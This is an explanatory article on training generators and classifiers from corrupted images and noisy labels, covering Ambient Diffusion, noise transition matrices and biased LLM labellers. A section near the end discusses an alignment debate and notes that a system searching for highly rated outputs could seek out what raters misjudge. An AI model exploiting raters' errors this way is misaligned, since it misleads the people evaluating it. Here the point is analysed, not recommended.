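In one experiment, AmbientGAN generated clear faces after being trained on photographs with 95 per cent of their pixels hidden. An ordinary GAN trained on the same photographs with the gaps filled in did much worse, because it learned the errors of the repair.

In another experiment, the researchers kept only two projections of each handwritten digit. Each projection recorded the sums of the pixels along parallel lines in a random direction. When the records included the directions, the generator reached an inception score (a measure of how recognisable and varied the images are) of 8.12, compared with 8.99 when trained on complete digits. Without the directions it scored 4.18, because rotating or mirroring a digit doesn't change the records it produces. With faces, the generator produced only crude outlines even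 when the directions were known.

### Damaging the images further

Most leading image generators are now *diffusion models* or closely related models. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to each image, in amounts ranging from very little to overwhelming, and a network learns to predict the original. Because the network minimises squared error, its best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards the network's prediction. The early steps, at high noise, set the overall composition, and the late steps add fine texture.

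*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to images with missing pixels, where a mask records which pixels are missing. If the network's predictions were scored only on the remaining pixels, it could fill the gaps with nonsense without penalty.

The researchers' solution is to hide more pixels, typically 10 per cent of those that remain. The network receives the further-damaged image, but the program scores the network's prediction on every pixel in the training image, including the newly hidden ones. Nothing in the input shows which gaps are new, so the network can only do well by filling all of them accurately. They compare this to marking a random selection of exam questions without telling the students which ones.

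Let xᵢ be the clean value of pixel i and hᵢ the network's prediction. If wᵢ is the probability that the training image contains pixel i, given the mask that the network receives, the average penalty is proportional to

Σ wᵢ E[(hᵢ − xᵢ)²].

If wᵢ is above zero, the best prediction is the average clean value of pixel i given the input. For images with 90 per cent of their pixels missing, the program hides a further 1 per cent, so wᵢ is 1/91 for every pixel missing from the input, which is small but still above zero. When a pixel is missing from every training image, wᵢ is zero, so the pixel drops out of the sum and any prediction is equally good.

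More generally, suppose the damage multiplies the clean image by a matrix A, and the further damage replaces A with Ã. The network learns the correct average if, for every Ã, the average of AᵀA over the possible original damage has full rank. This means that, given Ã, every component of the image must have some chance of having survived the original damage. The damage must also be unrelated to the content of the image. If it hid mostly dark pixels, the visible ones would be too bright on average.

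#### How image quality falls with damage

Researchers usually measure generators by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of clean ones. Lower is better. These are the scores of Ambient Diffusion on human faces (CelebA-HQ), animal faces (AFHQ) and small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10):

| Pixels missing from every training image | Human faces | Animal faces | Small pictures |
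|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 10.1 | 28.9 |
| 80% | 11.2 | 16.8 | 46.3 |
| 90% | 25.5 | 41.0 | – |

The images of human faces lose the least quality, perhaps because they are larger and resemble one another. Some of the loss comes from an approximation in how the model generates images. A diffusion model should predict from the complete noisy image, but this network has learned to predict only from images with gaps. The researchers therefore pick one mask and use it throughout generation, which tends to blur the hidden areas. They proved that an exact method exists but found no practical way to carry it out.

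The network can also fill in damaged photographs directly. When 80 per cent of a face was missing, it restored the image more accurately than two methods that used a diffusion model trained on clean faces. Those methods had to adapt a general model to the task, whereas this network was trained specifically for it.

Researchers sometimes damage training images on purpose so that a generator cannot copy them. When Daras and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on 3,000 photographs of celebrities, it often produced near-copies. When they deleted 80 per cent of the pixels before training, they saw no near-copies, though the generated images were somewhat worse. They make no strict claim about privacy.

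### Why a few clean images help so much

Gaussian noise over every pixel of every training image causes a different problem. A diffusion model trains on noisy images anyway, so researchers can use these images for the noise levels above their own. Let the training images x_n have noise with standard deviation σ_n, and let the program add more until the total is σ_t. The network learns to predict the training image from the noisier one, x_t. The average clean image x₀ is then

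E[x₀ | x_t] = (σ_t² E[x_n | x_t] − σ_n² x_t) / (σ_t² − σ_n²).

Suppose the original noise has a variance of 1 and the added noise a variance of 3. If a pixel has the value 10 after the noise is added and the network predicts 7 for the training image, the estimated added noise is 3. That should be three quarters of the total noise, so the estimate for the clean pixel is 10 − 4 = 6.

This formula gives no information about noise levels below σ_n, where a diffusion model adds fine texture. Researchers can extend the predictions to these levels by requiring them to agree across noise levels, but this makes training two to three times slower, and the results are still worse than those from training on clean data.

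In principle, the noisy images determine the clean distribution. But *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution* (Lu, Wu and Yu, 2025) shows that the error falls only with a power of the logarithm of the sample size n, as in the tumour example. At the paper's rate of 1/(log n)², going from 50,000 images to 50 million would reduce the error less than threefold.

In *How much is a noisy image worth?*, Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) trained more than 80 models to measure how much clean images help. The noise in the table below is mild, with about 1/26 of the signal's power. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million varied photographs.

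| Training data | Small pictures | Human faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% of the images, clean | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| The same 10% clean, the other 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Neither the clean tenth nor the noisy images gave good results alone, but training on both gave results close to those from a fully clean dataset. For the small pictures, a mixture with only 1 per cent clean images still brought the FID down to 3.53.

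The model learns from the noisy images how whole pictures vary, which takes many examples. It can learn the finest texture only from the clean images, but predicting texture requires just a small patch, and each clean image contains many.

Daras and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 1.75 of these noisy images are worth one clean image, as long as at least a tenth of the images are clean. People who need accurate fine detail may need more noisy images to replace each clean one, because FID penalises errors in texture less than errors in structure.

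Their theoretical model also explains why the exchange rate is so much worse without clean images. In the model, the population has only k distinct images, seen through noise. A sample whose noise has standard deviation σ counts as 1/σ⁴ of a sample with standard deviation 1 for finding the broad directions in which the images differ, but as only 1/σ^(4k−2) for telling the images apart. With five images and σ = 2, these values are 1/16 and 1/262,144.

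### Recovering what the damage always erases

Lu, Wu and Yu use clean images in a different method, called SFBD. They first train a diffusion model on the clean images, then use it to remove the noise from all the noisy ones, continue training on the results, and repeat the last two steps. On the small pictures, this gave an FID of 6.31 with 4 per cent clean images and 3.58 with 10 per cent. The clean images can also come from a similar collection.

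In December 2025, Lu, Yu and Lo (2025), in *SFBD-OMNI*, extended the method to any damage that a program can simulate. Let p(x) be the current estimate of how common the clean image x is, r(y|x) the probability that the damage turns x into y, and q(y) the share of the records that look like y. Each round replaces p(x) with

p(x) × Σ q(y) r(y|x) / m(y),

where the sum runs over all records y, and m(y) is how common y would be if the current estimate were correct. This is the Richardson–Lucy rule from astronomy, with whole images in place of pixels. A neural network approximates the calculation, because nobody could list every possible image.

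The clean distribution can be identified from images with randomly hidden pixels or Gaussian noise, but not from colour photographs converted to grey. Grey faces show the shapes of noses and the positions of eyes, but any colouring with the right brightness would fit them. Like Richardson–Lucy with a 50/50 blur, the method then keeps whatever the initial guess contained.

Lu, Yu and Lo supply the missing colours by mixing some clean photographs into every round of training, usually with a weight of 20 per cent. As this weight approaches zero, the method produces the distribution closest to the clean photographs among all those that fit the grey records. The table compares its FID with that of the best earlier method they tested. Every method in the table had the same 50 clean images for each collection.

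| Damage | Identifiable, according to Lu, Yu and Lo | Best earlier method | SFBD-OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pixels hidden, small pictures | yes | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Gaussian noise, small pictures | yes | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Conversion to grey, small pictures | no | 109.0 | 32.6 |
| Conversion to grey, human faces | no | 59.0 | 11.9 |
| Gaussian blur, human faces | no | 91.9 | 11.6 |

Fifty photographs help more when the generator is learning faces than when it is learning small pictures of frogs, ships and lorries, probably because faces vary less in colour. The grey images cannot correct any bias in the 50 photographs. If none of the 50 showed red hair, the generator would be unlikely to produce it.

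Gaussian blur is classified as non-identifiable in practice, although Bora and colleagues proved that the clean distribution is identifiable in theory after Gaussian blur and noise. A perfect Gaussian blur erases no frequency completely, but one as wide as in this test would reduce the contrast of stripes one pixel wide to about three billionths of its original value. Rounding the pixel values would then erase the stripes.

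Lu, Yu and Lo also ran their method on small noisy pictures without any clean images. The FID levelled off at 80.4, compared with 10.8 when the method had 50 clean images. They conclude that relying on damaged images alone is impractical, which is too strong as a general claim. The all-noisy model in *How much is a noisy image worth?* reached 11.9 on these pictures at the same nominal noise level, so much of the failure comes from starting Lu, Yu and Lo's method with an untrained network. Still, no method without clean images has come near the 2.0 that clean data gives.

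### When nobody can describe the damage

All these methods need a forward model, even if it is only a program that imitates the damage. But photographs from the web may be blurred, compressed or badly lit in ways that nobody recorded. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) replaces the forward model with a set of good images and a set of bad ones.

The method uses the fact that noise makes different images look alike. It trains a classifier to tell good images from bad ones at every noise level, then finds the lowest level at which the classifier can barely do better than guessing. In one test with slightly blurred images, that level was 1.64. The generator can train on the bad images above that level, where they are nearly as useful as good ones, and relies mainly on the good images below it.

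Training can also use unrelated images at very low noise, because predicting texture needs only a small patch. A second classifier finds the largest patch size at which the unrelated images look the same as the good ones. An image may therefore be useful at high and low noise but not in between.

Noise hides fine detail first, so the method works best for damage to fine detail, such as blur. It works less well for shifts in colour, low contrast, fog or missing areas, which remain visible until the noise is very strong. A collection of paintings whose purples had all turned blue would be hard to handle. In the extreme case, hiding the damage would require so much noise that no useful information would remain in the bad images, and they might as well be discarded. Some systematic error also remains at any finite noise level, because the good and bad images never become exactly alike. *Ambient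 Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the same approach to generators of discrete data.

### Restoring individual images

Scientists often want to restore a particular image instead of generating new ones. They usually train a network on pairs of damaged and clean images. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, Tachella and Davies (2026) point out that needing clean images limits this method to problems that someone has already solved. Simulated clean images miss some of the complexity of real ones, and using a longer exposure or a higher dose to get a clean image can change the imaging process itself.

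*Self-supervised* methods train on the damaged images alone. The simplest one uses two noisy pictures of the same scene, y₁ = x + e₁ and y₂ = x + e₂. If the errors are conditionally independent and e₂ averages zero, a network f that predicts y₂ from y₁ has an average squared error of

E‖f(y₁) − y₂‖² = E‖f(y₁) − x‖² + E‖e₂‖².

The last term does not depend on the network, so training on noisy pairs has the same optimum as training on clean images. Tachella and Davies call such a training objective *unbiased*.

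With only one picture of each scene, researchers can use Stein's unbiased risk estimate if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ². For an image of n pixels, the error on the clean image is

E‖f(y) − x‖² = E‖f(y) − y‖² + 2σ² E[D] − nσ²,

where D adds up how strongly each output pixel responds to its own input pixel. A network that simply copies its input matches the noisy image perfectly, but D is then n, and the formula correctly gives an error of nσ². *Integrating Amortized Inference with Diffusion Models for Learning Clean Distribution* (2024) describes two methods, SURE-Score and GSURE, that train diffusion models with this estimate.

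Recovering missing information requires either damage that varies or an extra assumption. Suppose a camera has one dead pixel in a fixed position. If every scene is just as likely to appear shifted by one pixel, what the dead pixel misses in one photograph will appear elsewhere in others. Tachella and Davies describe how researchers can build such assumptions into a network. The assumption is reasonable for street scenes but not for passport photographs, because the nose is always in the middle and a dead pixel there would always miss it. It also doesn't help with a blur that is the same across the whole image, since shifting the scene only shifts the blurred picture.

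### Scientific images that have no clean version

In medicine, researchers have used AmbientGAN to learn how anatomy varies between people. *Progressively-Growing AmbientGANs For Learning Stochastic Object Models From Imaging Measurements* (2020) explains that an ordinary GAN cannot do this because scanners provide only noisy, indirect measurements. *Advancing the AmbientGAN for learning stochastic object models* (2021) extends the approach to three-dimensional objects.

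When no clean images exist, researchers cannot calculate a meaningful FID. They can still damage the generated images and compare the results with held-out real records. A mismatch shows that the generator or the forward model is wrong, but a match provides no evidence about anything the damage always erases. In the two-pixel example, a generator that had learned the wrong population would pass this test if the damage always hid the right-hand pixel.

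Most tests use simulated damage so that clean images are available for comparison. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich, 2026) tested a new generator on simulated images from cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules. The images showed an antibody in a range of shapes, and in the hardest test the noise was 1,000 times stronger than the signal.

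*Flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to move points along straight lines from random noise to images. Urbański and colleagues first train it directly on the noisy images. They then use the known properties of the noise to calculate a correction, stop the generator 95 per cent of the way along the path, and replace its output with the average of the clean images that could have produced it.

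This method needs no clean images. At the noise level in the earlier table, it reached an FID of about 9.7 on the small pictures and 10.1 on human faces, better than the 11.9 and 13.0 of the diffusion models trained only on noisy images. It did worse than those models at lower noise levels, possibly because its underlying generator is weaker.

On the hardest antibody images, the correction reduced the FID from 431 to 224. The generated particles look clean, but 224 is still a very large distance from the real distribution. The final jump may contribute to this distance because it produces averages, which vary less than the things they average. For example, if a Gaussian quantity and the Gaussian noise added to it each have a variance of 1, the best estimates of the quantity have a variance of only one half. A biologist studying which shapes an antibody takes could therefore see too few unusual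 ones. Urbański and colleagues present the test only as a check on generation under extreme noise, not as a way to determine molecular structure. They also warn that the method may fail if researchers describe the noise wrongly.

Lu, Yu and Lo tried SFBD-OMNI on satellite images and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans with simulated damage. They found that some artefacts remained, and they suggest that practical use may require more knowledge of the particular field.

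Ambient Diffusion fine-tuned a large general-purpose image model on 155 MRI scans of brains with tumours, after covering a random quarter of each scan. The model produced scans that looked complete, but the paper reports no measurement of their accuracy. Much of the information must have come from the model's earlier training. The training scans had also been shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the model's existing enlarging stages added the extra detail in the 256 by 256 images it generated. A doctor could not treat that detail as evidence of what brain tumours look like.

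## Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of several classes, may have to learn from intact pictures with wrong labels, whereas the generators in the previous section learned from damaged pictures. The target is the correct label, and the degradation process is whatever led a person or program to record a different one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) showed that a neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when nearly nine in ten of its training labels are wrong. This result depended on the experiments' design, which ensured that no wrong label was more common than the correct one.

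### Adding random labels to correct ones

Rolnick and colleagues started with correctly labelled images and added a fixed number of noisy labels for each correct one. They usually showed the network the same image again with a label drawn at random from all the classes, so some of these labels were correct by chance. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled images.

| Images | Random labels per correct label | Share of labels that are correct | Share for each wrong label | Accuracy |
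|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Larger networks were more robust to the noise. When the digits had 100 random labels for every correct one, a single-layer network reached only 40 per cent accuracy.

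Real labelling errors favour some classes over others, so the researchers also tested biased noise, using 20 noisy labels for each correct digit label. Without bias, the correct digit gets 14.3 per cent of the labels and each wrong digit 9.5 per cent. They raised the share of one wrong digit until it equalled that of the correct one, and gave the other wrong digits gradually smaller shares. The favoured digit was the one networks most often confuse with the correct digit, the one they least often confuse with it, or a random one.

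The bias made little difference until the two labels were almost equally common, and then accuracy fell sharply. The paper shows this result only in a graph, from which readers have estimated an accuracy of about 50 per cent when the two were equally common. A network that guessed between the two labels would get the same score. The experiment did not include a wrong label that was more common than the correct one.

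### Why the correct label still wins

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*. The penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the recorded label. With enough data, the network's probabilities approach the frequencies of the recorded labels for each kind of image. With 20 random labels per correct one, an ideal network would therefore give a handwritten 3 a 14.3 per cent probability of being a 3. It would still be right every time, because the correct label would have the highest probability and the test counts only the top label.

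More data can overcome unbiased noise, because the problem is one of estimation. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits when they added 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when they added 50. Including the random labels, the total rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51. Since random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller lead should take about (51/11)², or 21, times as many labels.

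The same averaging happens during training, which adjusts the network after each batch of examples. Within a batch, the effects of random labels roughly cancel out. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise. When the researchers replaced the random labels with their exact average effect, as if each batch were infinitely large, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

Each image appeared many times with different labels, so the network might just have learned the most common label for each one. To check this, the researchers attached the noisy labels to new images instead, and the results were essentially the same.

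### The noise transition matrix

Researchers who study wrong labels call van Rooyen and Williamson's table of transition probabilities a *noise transition matrix*. Write Tᵢⱼ for the probability that an image of class i receives the label j. If pᵢ is the probability that a certain kind of image belongs to class i, the recorded frequency of label j is

qⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all classes i.

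Suppose people sort photographs into wolves and dogs. They label 30 per cent of the wolves as dogs and 10 per cent of the dogs as wolves:

| | Recorded as wolf | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If p is the true probability that a photograph of some kind shows a wolf, the recorded probability is

q = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

For clear photographs, p is 1 or 0, so q is 0.7 or 0.1, and a classifier that picks the more common recorded label is right in both cases. But if half of the blurry photographs of some kind show wolves, q is 0.4 for those photographs. The classifier calls a photograph a wolf only if q exceeds 0.5, which requires p to exceed two thirds. So even if 60 per cent of them show wolves, it will call them all dogs, however many labels it is trained on.

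Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Label Noise*. If every image clearly belongs to one class, the most common recorded label is always correct if and only if the largest entry in each row of the matrix is for the correct label. If images can be ambiguous in any way, the errors must also be spread evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, up to 90 per cent of the labels can be wrong before the correct label stops being the most common. In the most extreme digit experiment, 89.1 per cent were wrong.

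### Correcting the threshold or the loss

If designers know the matrix, they can train an ordinary classifier on the recorded labels and change only its threshold. Let a be the share of wolves recorded as dogs and b the share of dogs recorded as wolves. Then

q = b + (1 − a − b)p.

As long as a + b is less than 1, q rises with p. The classifier should therefore answer "wolf" when q exceeds its value at p = ½, which is

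(1 − a + b)/2.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula. For the wolves and dogs, the threshold is (1 − 0.3 + 0.1)/2, or 0.4. When a and b are equal, the threshold stays at one half.

Designers can also correct the *loss*, the penalty that training minimises. In *forward correction*, the network predicts the true probability p, and the program passes this prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the recorded label. The penalty in the example is

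−log(0.1 + 0.6p) if the record is "wolf", and −log(0.9 − 0.6p) if it is "dog".

If a share q of similar photographs have the label "wolf", the average penalty is

−q log(0.1 + 0.6p) − (1 − q) log(0.9 − 0.6p).

The two expressions in brackets add up to 1. An average of this form is lowest when the first expression equals q, which gives p = (q − 0.1)/0.6. This is the true probability, so with unlimited data the network learns the target.

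#### When the exact matrix does not help

Researchers often blamed the disappointing performance of these corrections on errors in the estimated matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested this by using the exact matrix. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training until it was no better than without the correction.

The formula above shows why. Suppose a photograph appears only once in the training data, with the label "dog". The penalty −log(0.9 − 0.6p) is lowest at p = 0. If the label is "wolf" instead, the penalty is lowest at p = 1. A network large enough to treat every photograph separately will therefore memorise every label, with or without the correction. The correction works only if the network has to give similar photographs similar answers.

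Feng and colleagues encouraged this by using a network that had already learned to describe images without labels. They froze it and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output, along with blends of pairs of training images. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 with evenly spread noise:

| Noise level | No correction | Forward correction alone | Forward correction on the frozen network | DivideMix, which filters out suspicious labels |
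|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% | 94.6% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 85.6% | 93.2% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% | 76.0% |

At the 90 per cent level, some of the random replacements must have been correct, or no method could have learned anything. The frozen network supplies a prior about which images are alike, and this seems to matter more than the matrix. The correction still helps, though. In a separate comparison on frozen features, it improved accuracy, mainly at high noise levels, and made the classifier's predicted probabilities more reliable.

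### Learning the flip rates from the labels alone

Designers seldom know the matrix, and they cannot work it out from the labels for one kind of image. As with the essays flagged as off-topic, many combinations of true share and flip rates would produce the same recorded frequency. Liu, Cheng and Zhang make this point in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022).

Comparing different kinds of image can reveal the flip rates if the matrix is the same for all of them and some are *anchor points*, images that certainly belong to one class. Photographs that can only show wolves are labeled "wolf" with frequency 0.7, and those that can only show dogs are labeled "wolf" with frequency 0.1. No photograph's frequency falls outside this range, so designers can find both flip rates from the highest and lowest "wolf" probabilities that a classifier learns, without knowing in advance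 which photographs are the anchor points.

They do need anchors to exist. Suppose only 90 per cent of the most wolf-like photographs show wolves. The highest recorded frequency is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.64. The designers would conclude that people mislabel 36 per cent of wolves, instead of the true 30 per cent, and would set the threshold at 0.37 instead of 0.40. The classifier would then answer "wolf" whenever the true probability exceeded 45 per cent.

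Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) give a weaker condition in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They describe the damage by the share of each recorded class that belongs to the other. If half the photographs show wolves, dogs make up 12.5 per cent of the recorded wolves, and wolves make up 25 per cent of the recorded dogs. These shares are identifiable if they add up to less than 1 and the true classes are *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither class's distribution of photographs is a mixture of the other's and something else.

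This condition can hold even if no photograph's class is completely certain, as long as some come arbitrarily close. Suppose a single measurement, such as snout length, follows a bell curve in each class. If the curves have different centres and the same width, they are mutually irreducible, because a wolf becomes ever more likely as snout length increases. If one curve is wider, it contains a small portion of the narrower one, so the condition fails, although this portion shrinks quickly as the centres move apart.

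Nobody can tell from the labels whether the condition is true. Blanchard and colleagues prove that any two different recorded classes have exactly one mutually irreducible explanation, which is the one with the most label noise. If the real classes overlap more than the condition allows, the method will overestimate the noise, as in the 90 per cent wolves example.

The assumptions are easier to defend when physics determines the contamination. Blanchard and colleagues wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays by the electrical pulses they produce in a detector. Laboratories cannot collect a pure sample of either, because the reactions that release neutrons also release gamma rays, and both are also present in background radiation. The mixing does not depend on a pulse's shape, so two contaminated samples can replace clean training data.

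### Measures that need no correction

Some measures of performance make the flip rates unnecessary. The *balanced error* is the average of the error rates in the two classes. If α is the share of dogs among the recorded wolves and β the share of wolves among the recorded dogs, Menon and colleagues show that

recorded balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2.

With shares of 12.5 and 25 per cent, a classifier with a true balanced error of 10 per cent has a measured error of 25 per cent on the recorded labels, and one with a true error of 20 per cent has a measured error of about 31 per cent. The measured errors are wrong but still rank the classifiers correctly, so designers can use the recorded labels to choose the best one. To minimise the balanced error, they set the threshold at the share of all photographs recorded as wolves, which they can find by counting.

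The same formula holds for the *area under the curve* (AUC), a common measure of ranking quality. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random wolf higher than a random dog. In the example, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.75, but a better ranking still gets a higher AUC.

Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is essentially the only measure of classification error that designers can optimise without knowing anything about the contamination. Optimising ordinary accuracy requires such knowledge unless the two flip rates are equal. But balanced error may not be the measure designers care about, for example if missing a wolf is much worse than raising a false alarm.

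### Errors that depend on the individual image

All these methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still relies on this assumption to estimate the matrix from noisy labels, and describes the assumption as effective in practice even when the noise varies between images. But people mislabel some images more often than others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misdiagnose than a clear one.

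Suppose a fifth of the wolf photographs were taken near houses, and people label 70 per cent of these wolves as dogs but mislabel only 20 per cent of the others. The overall mislabelling rate is still 30 per cent (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). Clear photographs of wolves near houses now have a recorded wolf frequency of 0.3, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.4, so the classifier classifies them as dogs. Balanced error does not help either, because classifying these wolves as dogs improves the recorded score.

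If the designers knew the error rates for this setting, they could use a threshold of (1 − 0.7 + 0.1)/2, or 0.2, and classify the wolves correctly. But they cannot infer those rates from the labels, because the same frequency of 0.3 would appear if people mislabelled wolves at the usual rate and only a third of the photographs near houses showed wolves. By the shift argument, collecting more labels of this kind would not show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues show that three independent labels for each image could do so, under conditions discussed with the case of several labellers.

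The harm from such errors depends on where they outnumber the correct labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that if this happens for a share ε of images in a task with K classes, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K. On the other images, ignoring the noise works almost as well as any method can in the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues also examined real human mistakes in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled. In its worst set of labels, 40 per cent are wrong. By comparing classifiers trained on the clean and the noisy labels, they estimated that a wrong label was the most common one for at most 4 per cent of images, so people seldom agreed on the same wrong answer for the same kind of picture. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, with no correction for noise, reached 95.7 per cent accuracy.

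Machine labellers may be more consistent in their mistakes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) studied labels that language models gave to items linked in a network. The errors fell repeatedly on the same items, whereas simulated class-dependent errors spread evenly. Errors on ambiguous items were not always the most harmful, and the paper suggests that a more structured bias can be worse.

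*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) shows mathematically why the location of errors matters. It considers two classes, one of them rare, separated by a straight boundary, with measurements that follow a bell curve. Its method averages the examples that carry the rarer label, and the average points towards the rare class. If most errors occur near the boundary, the mislabelled examples lie in roughly the same direction and strengthen the signal. If errors occur at the same rate everywhere, most come from the middle of the common class and weaken the signal.

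Suppose the rare class makes up a share p of the data and the designers want a classifier with an error rate of about p. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/p when the label errors are near the boundary, and as 1/p² when they are evenly spread and the designers use the best known efficient method. For a class that makes up 1 per cent of the data, evenly spread errors therefore require about a hundred times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, however, no example is more likely to have the wrong label than the right one.

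Researchers have also begun to build tests with more realistic errors. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the predictions and uncertainty of a network trained on clean medical images to decide which labels to change. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates label errors by blurring or covering parts of the images, so researchers can trace each error to a known cause.

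### The dispute over human ratings

The digit experiments later became part of an argument about AI systems trained on human ratings. In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a character called Simplicia points out that networks stay accurate with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. She asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance. A commenter replies by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. He calls raters' mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a system will learn if it learns to predict the ratings. Those who follow him add that for some inputs the most common answer will be wrong, and the system will give that answer.

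Defenders of the optimistic reading reply that the digit experiments did include errors that followed a simple rule, and that labelling many 4s as 9s hardly reduced accuracy. Critics answer that the network probably did learn the rule and gave 9 a higher probability for images of 4s, which the test would have missed because it counted only the network's top answer.

The critics are right about the mechanism. Cross-entropy trains a network to reproduce the frequencies of the labels, so accuracy should fall when a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one, and it does. Once the wrong label is more common, a network that learned the labels perfectly would give the wrong answer every time. But the defenders are right that an error can be regular without changing the top answer. To change it, the error must also be more common than the correct answer for some kind of input.

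The digit experiments don't show how often this happens with people, because the researchers chose the label frequencies. CIFAR-10N suggests it is uncommon when people name the object in a small picture. That is an easy task, and raters may agree on a wrong answer much more often when they judge a long technical argument.

The experiments also differ from training on ratings in how the system uses what it has learned. A classifier outputs only its top answer, which small biases usually don't change, but they do shift an average rating. If raters add half a point for a confident tone, a model that predicts their average rating will add half a point too, even if most raters still prefer the better answer in most comparisons. Rolnick and colleagues also tested their networks on ordinary digits, where mistakes on 1 per cent of images lower accuracy by only one percentage point. A system that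 searches for highly rated outputs, however, could find the few kinds that raters misjudge and produce mostly those.

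## Texts labelled by several imperfect language models

Social scientists increasingly use language models instead of human raters to label texts, and then analyse the labels as data. They might ask a model which political advertisements are negative, or which online complaints accuse officials of wrongdoing. Each text's correct label is part of the target, but researchers usually care more about a quantity calculated from the labels, such as a share, a trend or a regression coefficient. Correct labels are expensive, but labels from a second or third model cost very little. Under certain conditions, the pattern of agreement between several flawed models can replace correct labels.

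### How labels that are 90 per cent accurate create a false trend

Suppose researchers want to know whether toxic comments are more common deeper in an online discussion. The true share is 10 per cent at every depth, from 0 (a comment that starts a discussion) to 6. A model catches 80 per cent of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. If all depths are equally common, its labels are 91 per cent accurate. But the share it flags rises from 12.5 per cent at depth 0 to 17.9 per cent at depth 6, so the researchers would find an increase that does not exist, and adding more comments would make it look more certain.

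*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses this example to explain a real case, in which crowd raters had judged 1.25 million news comments. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to their labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to those of the model Claude Haiku 5.5.

The main cause was the word "you". Haiku flagged 12 per cent of the harmless comments with no second-person words, but 51 per cent of those with four or more. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Comments deep in a discussion are usually replies to someone, so they contain more second-person words. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to the third person throughout a sample of the comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

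Researchers usually check a model by measuring how well it agrees with human labels, but Yue and Vance prove that overall agreement is a poor guide to whether the model's labels show the right trend. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On these comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged the right number of comments could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

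Correcting for the model's overall error rates made the estimate worse. The usual correction divides the slope by the share of toxic comments that the model flags minus the share of harmless comments that it flags. For Haiku this difference is about 0.46, so the correction increased the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction works only if the error rates are the same at every depth.

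Even constant error rates can distort the measured share of a rare category. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform where 0.1 per cent of the content breaks the rules. If a model catches 90 per cent of that content and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else, the measured share is 0.19 per cent, almost twice the true share.

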